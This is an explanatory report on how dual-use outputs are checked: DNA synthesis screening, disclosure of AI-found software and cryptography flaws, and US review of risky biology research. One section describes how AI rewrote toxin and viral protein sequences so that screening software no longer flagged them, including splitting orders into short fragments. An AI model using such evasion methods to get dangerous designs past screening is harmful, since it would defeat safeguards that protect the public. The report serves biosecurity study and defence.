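Neither the signature nor the log shows that anyone judged the plan well. If the program mistakes a toxin for a harmless protein, the signature on the passport is still valid. The plan itself may also be wrong, because other software fills in its details and BioFirewall does not check that they match what the researcher intends to build. After a failure, a reliable record could still help investigators see which rules and evidence led to the decision, but its reliability would depend on who had kept the key.

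### What happens when someone orders the DNA?

In synthesis screening, software searches a database for the closest match to the ordered sequence. If that match is a known *sequence of concern*, such as part of a listed pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. Otherwise the company can clear it. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond sequence similarity* that screening is supposed to rule out danger with high confidence, but in practice it can rule out only known sequences and their close variants.

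Official lists don't fully specify what the software should look for, because government databases are not organised by sequence. So the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, maintains a shared database of sequences, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025). In 2025 the group set up a separate consortium to work with outside experts on a list of what screening should catch.

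When the software flags an order, staff assess whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. They can verify the customer's identity, look for publications or other links to the scientific community, and ask about the project. For high-risk orders, companies often request documents showing that the institution is legitimate, along with signed approval from its biosafety officer, according to Carter and Butchello. The vaccine researcher would probably face these questions, and the company could make the DNA or refuse, depending on her answers. Companies can also report suspicious customers to the police, according to *How to secure the DNA supply chain* by IFP, a US think tank.

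The biosafety officer's approval is the clearest sign-off in this process, because a person with relevant expertise approves a particular order. The company still decides whether to ship, and that decision depends on the officer having understood the project and answered honestly. A forged approval could defeat the check unless the company's staff contacted the institution themselves.

IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, though that figure is for specialists in the field, not the staff who handle flagged orders. Real attacks seem extremely rare. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported in 2025 that James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. He can count only the attempts that somebody noticed, but if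 he is roughly right, nearly all the customers whom staff investigate are innocent.

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced its screening standard in 2009 and has since revised it twice, according to *ADAPT* (2026), a proposal for detecting biological threats that involve AI. The consortium's members represent most of the global market, according to Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. By April 2026 the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU had put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). Where screening remains voluntary, a customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen.

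### Can AI redesign a toxin to get past screening?

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could rewrite the sequence of a dangerous protein so that screening software no longer recognised it. They compared this to paraphrasing a sentence, because the aim was to change the sequence while keeping the protein's shape and function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

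Researchers used AI to produce about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. Screening software caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers then worked with DNA makers and software developers on patches that greatly improved detection of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Science News reported that the patched software missed about 3% of variants.

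The research was dual-use, so the team had to decide whom to tell before a fix was available. It worked confidentially with the companies concerned and borrowed from how cybersecurity teams handle newly discovered flaws. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, later set up tiered access to the study's sensitive data and tools. Carter and Butchello cite this as an example of managed access.

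The study was done entirely on computers, so it did not show whether any of the redesigned proteins would work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with harmless proteins (*Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, 2025). They found that common design tools from early 2024 could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein. This is reassuring about those tools but weak evidence about later ones.

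In July 2026, much of the original team published a further study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether the patched software would still recognise redesigned proteins if a customer ordered the DNA in short pieces. They divided 5,505 sequences of concern into about 700,000 fragments and added about 170,000 fragments from harmless proteins.

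Two of the four screening programs performed well without further changes, even on fragments 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. A 2024 US government framework asked for screening of fragments of at least 200 nucleotides, and recommended that companies be able to screen fragments as short as 50 by October 2026. One of the other two programs missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

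The four programs still varied considerably in performance. On the shortest fragments in that range, they scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means perfect classification and 0 means no better than chance. A DNA maker's protection therefore depends partly on which program it buys, and a program that does well against ordinary threats may do worse against redesigned ones.

The test was also easier than it might appear, because the researchers used only designs that at least three of the four programs had already caught as complete sequences. The results therefore show whether dividing a recognisable design helps to hide it, but not how the programs would handle the designs they had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that make DNA or screening software. Their involvement made the patches possible, but it also means some companies helped to evaluate their own products.

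Any program that relies on resemblance to known proteins becomes less useful as designs move further from them. In 2026 Wittmann and colleagues judged that current AI tools still largely couldn't make proteins unfamiliar enough to defeat patched screening. They want new software that predicts what a sequence does and considers the customer and related orders, but no such system was ready for operational use. Until one is, the staff who question customers may be the only people able to stop a dangerous design that the software doesn't recognise.

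### The last check, in the laboratory

A laboratory that builds designs for clients has one more chance to refuse a design. Carter and colleagues proposed testing a screening system at a contract research organisation, a company that does research for paying customers, because such a company has a strong financial incentive to accept every job. The trial would count false alarms and show whether staff could understand the warnings. This would be more informative than another test on a prepared list of sequences.

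Automated laboratories make the check more urgent. Ali and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI models wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA with the intended sequence. They say most links between design software and automated laboratories are still simulations or trial runs. Once these links are in regular use, a laboratory could build a design that no scientist has read, unless the process includes a mandatory stop.

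BioFirewall's requirement for a valid passport would provide a stopping point, but software would usually make the decision. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* proposes requiring human authorization for every physical experiment, which would add a named person to the process. But if the laboratory ran hundreds of experiments a day, reviewing each one properly would remove much of the speed that made automation attractive.

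## Who decides whether security flaws found by AI are disclosed?

The AI company whose model finds a flaw usually decides whether to report it and when to publish the details. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI follow written policies. But in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. No published policy clearly covered that case, and the companies consulted the US government privately while working out what to disclose.

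An attacker often needs only a good description of a software flaw to exploit it. One of the flaws Anthropic (2026) has made public was in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. The flaw let someone forge the digital certificates that prove a server's identity. The library's developers needed the details to fix it, but the same details could have helped a criminal impersonate a bank.

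### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers report flaws through *coordinated disclosure*. The finder first reproduces the flaw to make sure it is real and judges how serious it is, then privately tells the *maintainer*, the person or group responsible for the software. The maintainer gets time to write a fix, or *patch*, before the finder publishes the details.

Many finders set a deadline and publish the flaw when it expires, even if no patch exists. This can put users at risk, but without a deadline a maintainer could ignore a flaw that somebody else may discover. Even after a patch is released, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, then target anyone who hasn't updated.

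| Company | Who confirms the flaw | Does a person approve each report? | When it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside security firms check some findings; Anthropic sends others directly | "Generally", under its policy | After 90 days; from January 2027, after 30 or 45 days depending on severity, or after a patch if that comes first |
| Google (Big Sleep) | A human expert, after the AI agent has reproduced the flaw | Yes | After 90 days, or 30 days after a patch that arrives in time |
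| OpenAI | A security engineer | Yes | No fixed deadline; usually with the maintainer's consent |

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) comes closer to requiring sign-off on individual outputs than the company's chatbot safeguards do. When an automated system finds a flaw, a security engineer must review the report before OpenAI sends it. When an engineer finds one, a second engineer reviews the report, and a program manager keeps the records. The reviewer checks whether the report is accurate and reproducible, not whether publishing it would be dangerous, and the policy doesn't specify who later decides that.

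According to *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI sets no fixed deadlines for disclosing flaws because it expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix. It can still publish a flaw without the maintainer's consent if attackers are already using it or the maintainer has not acted diligently. Open deadlines are considerate towards overworked maintainers, but they give slow ones little reason to hurry.

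Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind developed with Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. When Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep in August 2025, it told TechCrunch that the agent had found and reproduced each one unaided, but that a human expert checked findings before Google reported them. That summer Google also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. This lets users know that a fix is due without giving attackers technical details.

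Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will shorten the company's disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, to 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

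The best reason for short deadlines is that other people have capable models too. VulnCheck, a security company, expects other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws while those flaws wait in Anthropic's queue, and attackers may exploit some of them first. But VulnCheck also hears from open-source projects that reports are overwhelming them, and a shorter deadline does not increase the time volunteers can spend on those reports.

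Anthropic's customers also make some of these decisions. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, maintainers or the public at their own discretion, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Companies can also restrict who can use a model to find flaws. OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

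### What happens when nobody checks the reports

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have received AI-generated security reports that the senders had not checked. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had described a real vulnerability. About 20% looked to him like "AI slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist. Three or four people typically had to examine each report. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

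If three people each spend an hour on every report and 5% of the reports are real, together they work 60 hours for each real flaw. If 94% are real, they work just over three. Stenberg objected to the lack of checking, not to the use of AI. In 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a long list of problems he had found with AI tools, and the team fixed dozens of them.

### Where human review becomes the bottleneck

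Anthropic publishes unusually detailed counts of what its models have found in open-source software. These figures run to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 | 37% of all reports |
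| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | 63% of all reports |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of all reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of all reports |

Only 5.8% of the reviewed findings proved false, which is very good by curl's standards. But the firms do not review a random sample, since Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. The findings counted as real also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Claude often overrates the danger, too. Anthropic reported in May that, of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

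Anthropic sent most of its reports (3,225 of 5,087) without the outside firms' independent check, although its policy is that a human security researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding it sends. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have looked at others. The company warns that these reports may contain false positives. If 5.8% were false, that would be nearly 190 reports.

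Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and the first half of the table supports this. Reviewers had not reached most of the candidates, and Anthropic had gone on to report fewer than a third of the 6,009 they had confirmed. Some of the rest were already known, but the company attributes part of the backlog to a lack of capacity.

More reviewers would not solve the whole problem. Maintainers are also falling behind, so faster review would mostly move the backlog from Anthropic to them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, or about one patch for every six or seven new reports. The true rate may be somewhat better, since Anthropic may not hear about every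 patch.

Anthropic's backlog of tens of thousands of unreported candidate flaws is itself a danger. Many are probably trivial or false, but a thief who stole the list could use Claude's notes to look for the real ones. There is also pressure to clear the backlog quickly, and a hurried reviewer may approve reports without really reading them. Even careful review failed to catch many reports that duplicated Anthropic's own earlier findings, and its totals fell in November after it discovered them, according to *About this dashboard* (2026).

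Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. His first objection still largely holds. The second is too harsh, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic partly makes up for the missing details with a public ledger containing a hash, or fingerprint, of each finding. When it later publishes a finding, anyone can use the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. But the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records, and the hashed document has no field for the person who approved the report.

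### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so there was little reason to delay publication.

Confirming a cryptographic attack can be harder than confirming a software bug. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the code. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster, like the one on AES, may need a mathematical proof. Software can check the proof, but a human expert often has to check that it proves the right theorem.

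In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

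Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had taken a similar view in a joint statement acknowledging the discoveries on 2 December. The NSA both protects sensitive US systems and breaks foreign codes. The three agencies urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said these methods rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

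Nobody has publicly identified the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" in which people speculated about what had been found, and some rumours claimed that RSA, a widely used encryption method, had been completely broken. Unrelated papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November added to the confusion, because they were about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum methods. The attack they describe would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

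#### Did the NSA ask the companies to stop?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit future work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA.

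Reuters then reported that three companies had complied. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had nearly stopped in November. An earlier report had described OpenAI's pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request from the Trump administration but says it is unclear whether every company obeyed.

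Several news organisations describe a request, but they rely heavily on unnamed sources, so its exact terms are uncertain. The joint statement does not mention a pause. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing the reports.

#### Should the research slow down, or only the disclosure?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that caution about publishing flaws should not stop people looking for them. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when people need time to prepare a defence, but doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept within one country or a handful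 of companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

The discoveries give her argument some support. Two companies separately found weaknesses in the same period, so a third plausibly could too, although the two have not said whether they found the same ones. If a foreign laboratory is likely to find such weaknesses anyway, a pause in the United States mainly deprives defenders of warning.

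The case for a pause rests partly on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from producing new results that could be stolen. He also reports that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough computing power. If progress depends on computing power that few others have, slowing the leaders could give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. That argument supports a short pause, but it is much weaker for an indefinite one because rivals' computers will improve too.

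### Who had the power to approve publication?

According to the public record, Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to publish after consulting the government. No known law required them to get the NSA's approval. But officials have the same leverage over publication that they showed over model releases in June, and VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models. Neither the companies nor the government has named the people who made the decision.

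Independent cryptographers had only an advisory role. As rumours spread in November, some of them formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a break in encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic showed the group and the US government its lattice papers before publishing them. This gave outside experts a chance to object, but Anthropic still made the decision. It is not publicly known whether the group has seen the withheld findings.

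No published procedure clearly governed the withheld findings either. Both companies' disclosure policies cover vulnerabilities in software, where a maintainer can issue a patch. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption may affect thousands of products with no maintainer in common, and the remedy is to replace the encryption. Anthropic's policy comes closest because it covers flaws that affect many projects at once, and in it the company promises to notify everyone concerned before publication. But the policy's deadlines make little sense for a change that takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and even they don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. US agencies have until 2035 to complete the change.

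VandeHei traces the private talks back to the summer, but the government warned the public only in December. According to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so an organisation with long-lived secrets could have used those months to protect them. But an earlier warning might also have told attackers where to look. Outsiders can't judge whether the companies and the government were right to wait, because the companies are withholding the dates.

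*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA is now considering formal restrictions, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings. Written rules could make it clearer who approves publication. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may want to keep a useful weakness secret. Without a time limit on its review, it could block publication indefinitely.

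## How well has dual-use review worked in the life sciences?

Dual-use review in biology has led researchers to change or abandon some risky projects, but nobody has measured how many it misses. The United States has had a formal policy on such research since 2012, so biology has a much longer record than AI. Even so, Evans (2023) acknowledged in *Beyond DURC*, a set of slides for the government's biosecurity advisers, that "we do not [yet] know what types of oversight work well".

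### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about H5N1 bird flu, which can kill people but does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States and Japan. Each team had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had helped fund the research.

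By then the experiments had passed at least two kinds of review. Scientists had judged the proposals worth funding, and biosafety reviewers had checked the precautions against accidents. But no US policy yet required anyone to ask before the work began whether the results might help someone make a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, considered that question only when the viruses already existed and the papers were awaiting publication.

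In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers and new information, it backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The papers had changed between the two recommendations, so the reversal doesn't prove that either was wrong. A third of the voting members still objected to Fouchier's paper, so a board with different members might have decided differently.

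Supporters of publication argued that the mutations would help scientists spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared the same information would help someone make a pandemic virus. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) later examined how to manage the publication of such work, including whether people could get the information in another way and what legitimate users would lose if journals withheld it. In Fouchier's case, the main finding was already public because he had described it at a conference in September 2011.

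It is still hard to judge whether publication was worth the risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *High Risk Research* (2026) that this kind of research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. Its sources disagreed about whether the work had led to vaccines or drugs.

A journal editor who receives a paper on dual-use research can publish it, cut parts of it or reject it, but cannot undo the experiment. Journals rarely publish how many manuscripts they screen for possible misuse, or how many they change or reject, so outsiders cannot calculate how often this check works. The 2026 US policy on high-risk biology may give editors more information. Under the policy, authors must describe their precautions and say whether their institution's committee has reviewed the research if a journal asks. A project's safety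 plan can also include warning the publisher before the authors submit a manuscript.

### Who signs at each step?

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the H5N1 papers. That policy and later ones in 2014 and 2017 moved the assessment of possible misuse from the finished manuscript to the start of the project. The 2026 policy keeps most of the same steps but requires more people to vouch for their answers.

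| Step | Policies of 2012 to 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The lead scientist checks the project against lists of 15 agents and seven experimental effects | The lead scientist attests in writing, whatever the pathogen |
| Institutional review | A committee of at least five people assesses the risk | A similar committee does this, and a designated contact certifies the application |
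| Risk mitigation plan | The scientist and institution write it, and the funding agency approves it | The same, but the plan must also keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Federal review | From 2017, a group at HHS advises on enhanced pathogens | One independent body advises on all potentially dangerous projects |
| Decision | The funding agency decides | The funding agency decides, but may not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous |

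Whether a project gets reviewed depends largely on how the scientist first assesses it. On a self-assessment form distributed by COGR, an association of research institutions, scientists who answer yes to any question are supposed to contact the review committee and wait for its guidance. Those who answer no to every question only have to watch for changes in their work, so the committee may never see the project.

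A risk mitigation plan can change the experiment, add security measures, or require tests of whether existing drugs and vaccines still work against the altered pathogen. It can also set out how the scientists will communicate their results. The H5N1 teams had to negotiate this with the board after writing their papers.

### The rules changed before anyone could test them

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the earlier ones. According to the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), the policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it.

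The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new grant terms, according to PolicyRisk's summary. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines for new rules had passed without any being issued. The replacement came in July 2026, more than a year after the order.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is keeping the affected projects on hold until its own guidance is ready. The policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027 in one passage and mid-November 2026 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) cites the earlier deadline. NIH does not appear to have published the guidance as of early December.

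Signing falsely can be expensive under the new grant terms. Anyone who accepts a federal life-science award must confirm that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for money. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

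NIH (2026) has also proposed a separate biosafety policy under which an authorised representative of each institution would sign an assurance of compliance, valid for four years. The signature would make the institution responsible for having good procedures, but the representative would not approve each experiment.

The largest change, described by Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, is that scientists must now judge a project's possible consequences instead of checking a short list of pathogens. This approach can cover new pathogens that aren't on a list, but it is harder to apply because two people may judge the same project differently. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate them, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford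 epidemiologist who has long called for stricter regulation, said that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

None of these policies has required review of most computer-only work. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered experiments with listed agents, so a design that existed only on a computer did not trigger them. The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design an enhanced pathogen or a new toxin. The 2026 policy still permits most purely computational design. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology, but according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

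### How many projects reached federal review?

Only four projects had reached the HHS review group by July 2025, about eight years after the department set up the process. The group advised on *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, which are pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the first three projects, all of them influenza research from a single NIH institute. NIH first funded two of them, on bird flu, in 2013, but they then fell under a government funding pause that began in 2014 and affected 21 NIH projects. The group reviewed both in 2018, and NIH adopted its recommendations and let the projects continue. The group found the third project acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced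 pathogen. The fourth project did not receive funding.

Review seems to have affected all four projects that reached the group, since HHS reports that the three funded projects changed or dropped part of their work. For two of the four, the group recommended changes to reduce risk and increase benefit, although it concluded that no safer method could answer the same scientific question. This is a good record, but it covers only projects that NIH had already recognised as worrying.

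The group could review only the projects that funding agencies sent it. Agencies had to refer work that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had not defined that phrase. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Under either reading, an agency could choose not to refer a project with a 30% chance of producing such a pathogen. The NIH institute that made the referrals told its staff to err on the side of including projects.

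The 2024 policy was meant to fix this. Duke University's *DURC-PEPP Frequently Asked Questions* quotes its definition, which says that an outcome is reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". The 2026 policy uses almost the same words to define when research has the potential to be dangerous. Under either definition, reviewers can't wait for near-certainty, but they still have to decide whether, for example, a 2% chance of a pandemic virus is trivial.

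GAO could not tell whether the HHS reviewers had the right expertise, because the department did not disclose who they were or how they applied their criteria. Officials had a serious reason for secrecy, since staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from tracing a recommendation to the people who made it. The independent body created by the 2026 policy must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

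The advisory board also found gaps in the system. In 2016 it found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review, but it wanted that subset overseen regardless of who funded it. In 2023 it concluded that the federal definition of an enhanced pathogen was too narrow and could leave risky projects unreviewed. The rules still don't cover most privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must now report potentially dangerous privately funded projects every year.

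There is less evidence about the institutional committees. In a spring 2024 survey of 520 US biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 407 answered a question about whether their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, and 50 of them did not know. About 38% of those who gave a figure said their institution had only one or two biosafety or biosecurity practitioners. Roughly 70% of those who described how they divided their time spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety (mainly preventing accidents) and the rest on biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). The survey suggests that many institutions have little specialist time for questions of misuse, though it did not test how well anyone judged a project.

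### Do experts agree on what is dangerous?

Experienced reviewers can disagree widely about the same project. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students each assessed some or all of four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. They answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for institutions, rated each project's overall risk from 1 to 5, and chose among eight precautions, such as closer monitoring.

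For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible scores. The experts also disagreed substantially about which precautions the teams should take. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%, even though the researchers had given them the government's definition. Their average was 46%, close to the students' 48%, but the experts' estimates varied more.

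On average, the experts rated the projects 0.6 points less risky than the students did. This might mean that experience helps people dismiss unrealistic threats, or that experts have become too used to the risks. The study could not show which explanation is right. It measured how much the raters agreed, but not how accurate they were, because nobody knows how dangerous the projects really were.

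The results probably exaggerate disagreement over ordinary research. The researchers chose projects that raised some concern, and none contained a listed agent that would have required formal review. Only 8 to 11 experts assessed each project, and they worked alone instead of in a committee. But projects without a listed agent are the kind that scientists must judge for themselves under the 2026 policy.

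Discussion could bring the members of a committee closer to agreement without making different committees agree with each other. Suppose that 30% of qualified reviewers would call a project high-risk, and that each institution picks a committee of five at random. About one committee in six would start with a majority who considered the project high-risk, and about one in six would start with no members who did. A scientist's chance of approval would then depend partly on where they worked.

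### Is dangerous work rare, or does review miss it?

Four referrals in eight years could mean that dangerous research is rare, that review misses most of it, or that the prospect of review leads researchers to drop dangerous experiments before they are referred. The NIH institute that referred the projects lets researchers go to department-level review, remove the work that would require it, or submit a new proposal. The count of four excludes projects from which researchers removed that work.

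According to GAO, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. Comparing the four with that total would not give a meaningful flag rate, because a scientist can study a listed agent without making it more dangerous, and a project that lasts several years appears in several annual totals.

Better evidence comes from two searches in which officials used different definitions. In 2014, NIH identified 21 projects for the pause on experiments expected to make influenza or certain coronaviruses more transmissible or harmful. In 2025, the government paused 40 projects under the broader executive order. These larger numbers suggest that the HHS group saw few cases partly because its definition was narrow.

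About half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, Huxiu reports, and critics pointed out that it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. The pauses therefore don't show that dozens of dangerous projects had escaped notice. The wider search probably caught more harmless research too, and it has kept some of it waiting for over a year.

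GAO reported in 2026 that it had found no source that definitively traced an illness or outbreak to gain-of-function research of concern, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The lack of a known disaster does not show that review has worked, because accidents would also be rare if review were weak but very few experiments were dangerous.

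The best way to tell these explanations apart is to have someone else review a random sample of the projects that scientists have declared safe. The 2026 policy is the first to allow this on a large scale. Under it, the independent body may audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year.

A full audit could be very informative. If auditors examined a random 25% of projects and recognised every mistake they saw, finding none would be good evidence that scientists had wrongly declared at most about ten projects safe. With *k* such mistakes, the chance of finding none would be about 0.75 to the power of *k*, which falls below 5% once *k* reaches 11. If auditors examined only 3%, a clean result would be compatible with almost 100 mistakes.

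However, the policy sets 25% as a maximum and does not require any audit. Auditors may also miss mistakes or disagree about what counts as one. A useful audit would therefore send some projects to two reviewers separately and publish how often they disagreed.

Until someone does this, low flag rates are not good evidence that biology review catches most dangerous work. The low number of referrals (four) probably reflects a narrow definition, the need for an agency to make the referral, and the rarity of the most dangerous experiments.

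### What carries over to AI outputs

A committee cannot review individual chatbot answers fast enough. The new federal body has 90 days to make a recommendation where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot company sent it 1,000 flagged conversations a day and each took 90 days, 90,000 would be waiting at any time. Human reviewers are already far behind on the software flaws that Anthropic's models find.

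Committees are better suited to decisions that are few enough to deliberate on and cover many later outputs. A company could use one to decide whether to release a model, what a filter should block, or whether a laboratory should get trusted access. The H5N1 case is a good argument for involving reviewers early. If a reviewer learns about a virology project only when the user asks for the last step, the model may already have helped with all the others.

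Reviewers of AI outputs also have some advantages over biology committees, which have to predict what an experiment will produce. If the system holds back a model's answer, a reviewer can read it before the user does. A company can also measure how often its reviewers disagree by having two of them judge the same conversations independently, across thousands of cases. This would be much cheaper than recruiting biologists to assess whole research projects. The company could also audit a random sample of the answers its filters let through, without waiting for a federal policy to permit it.

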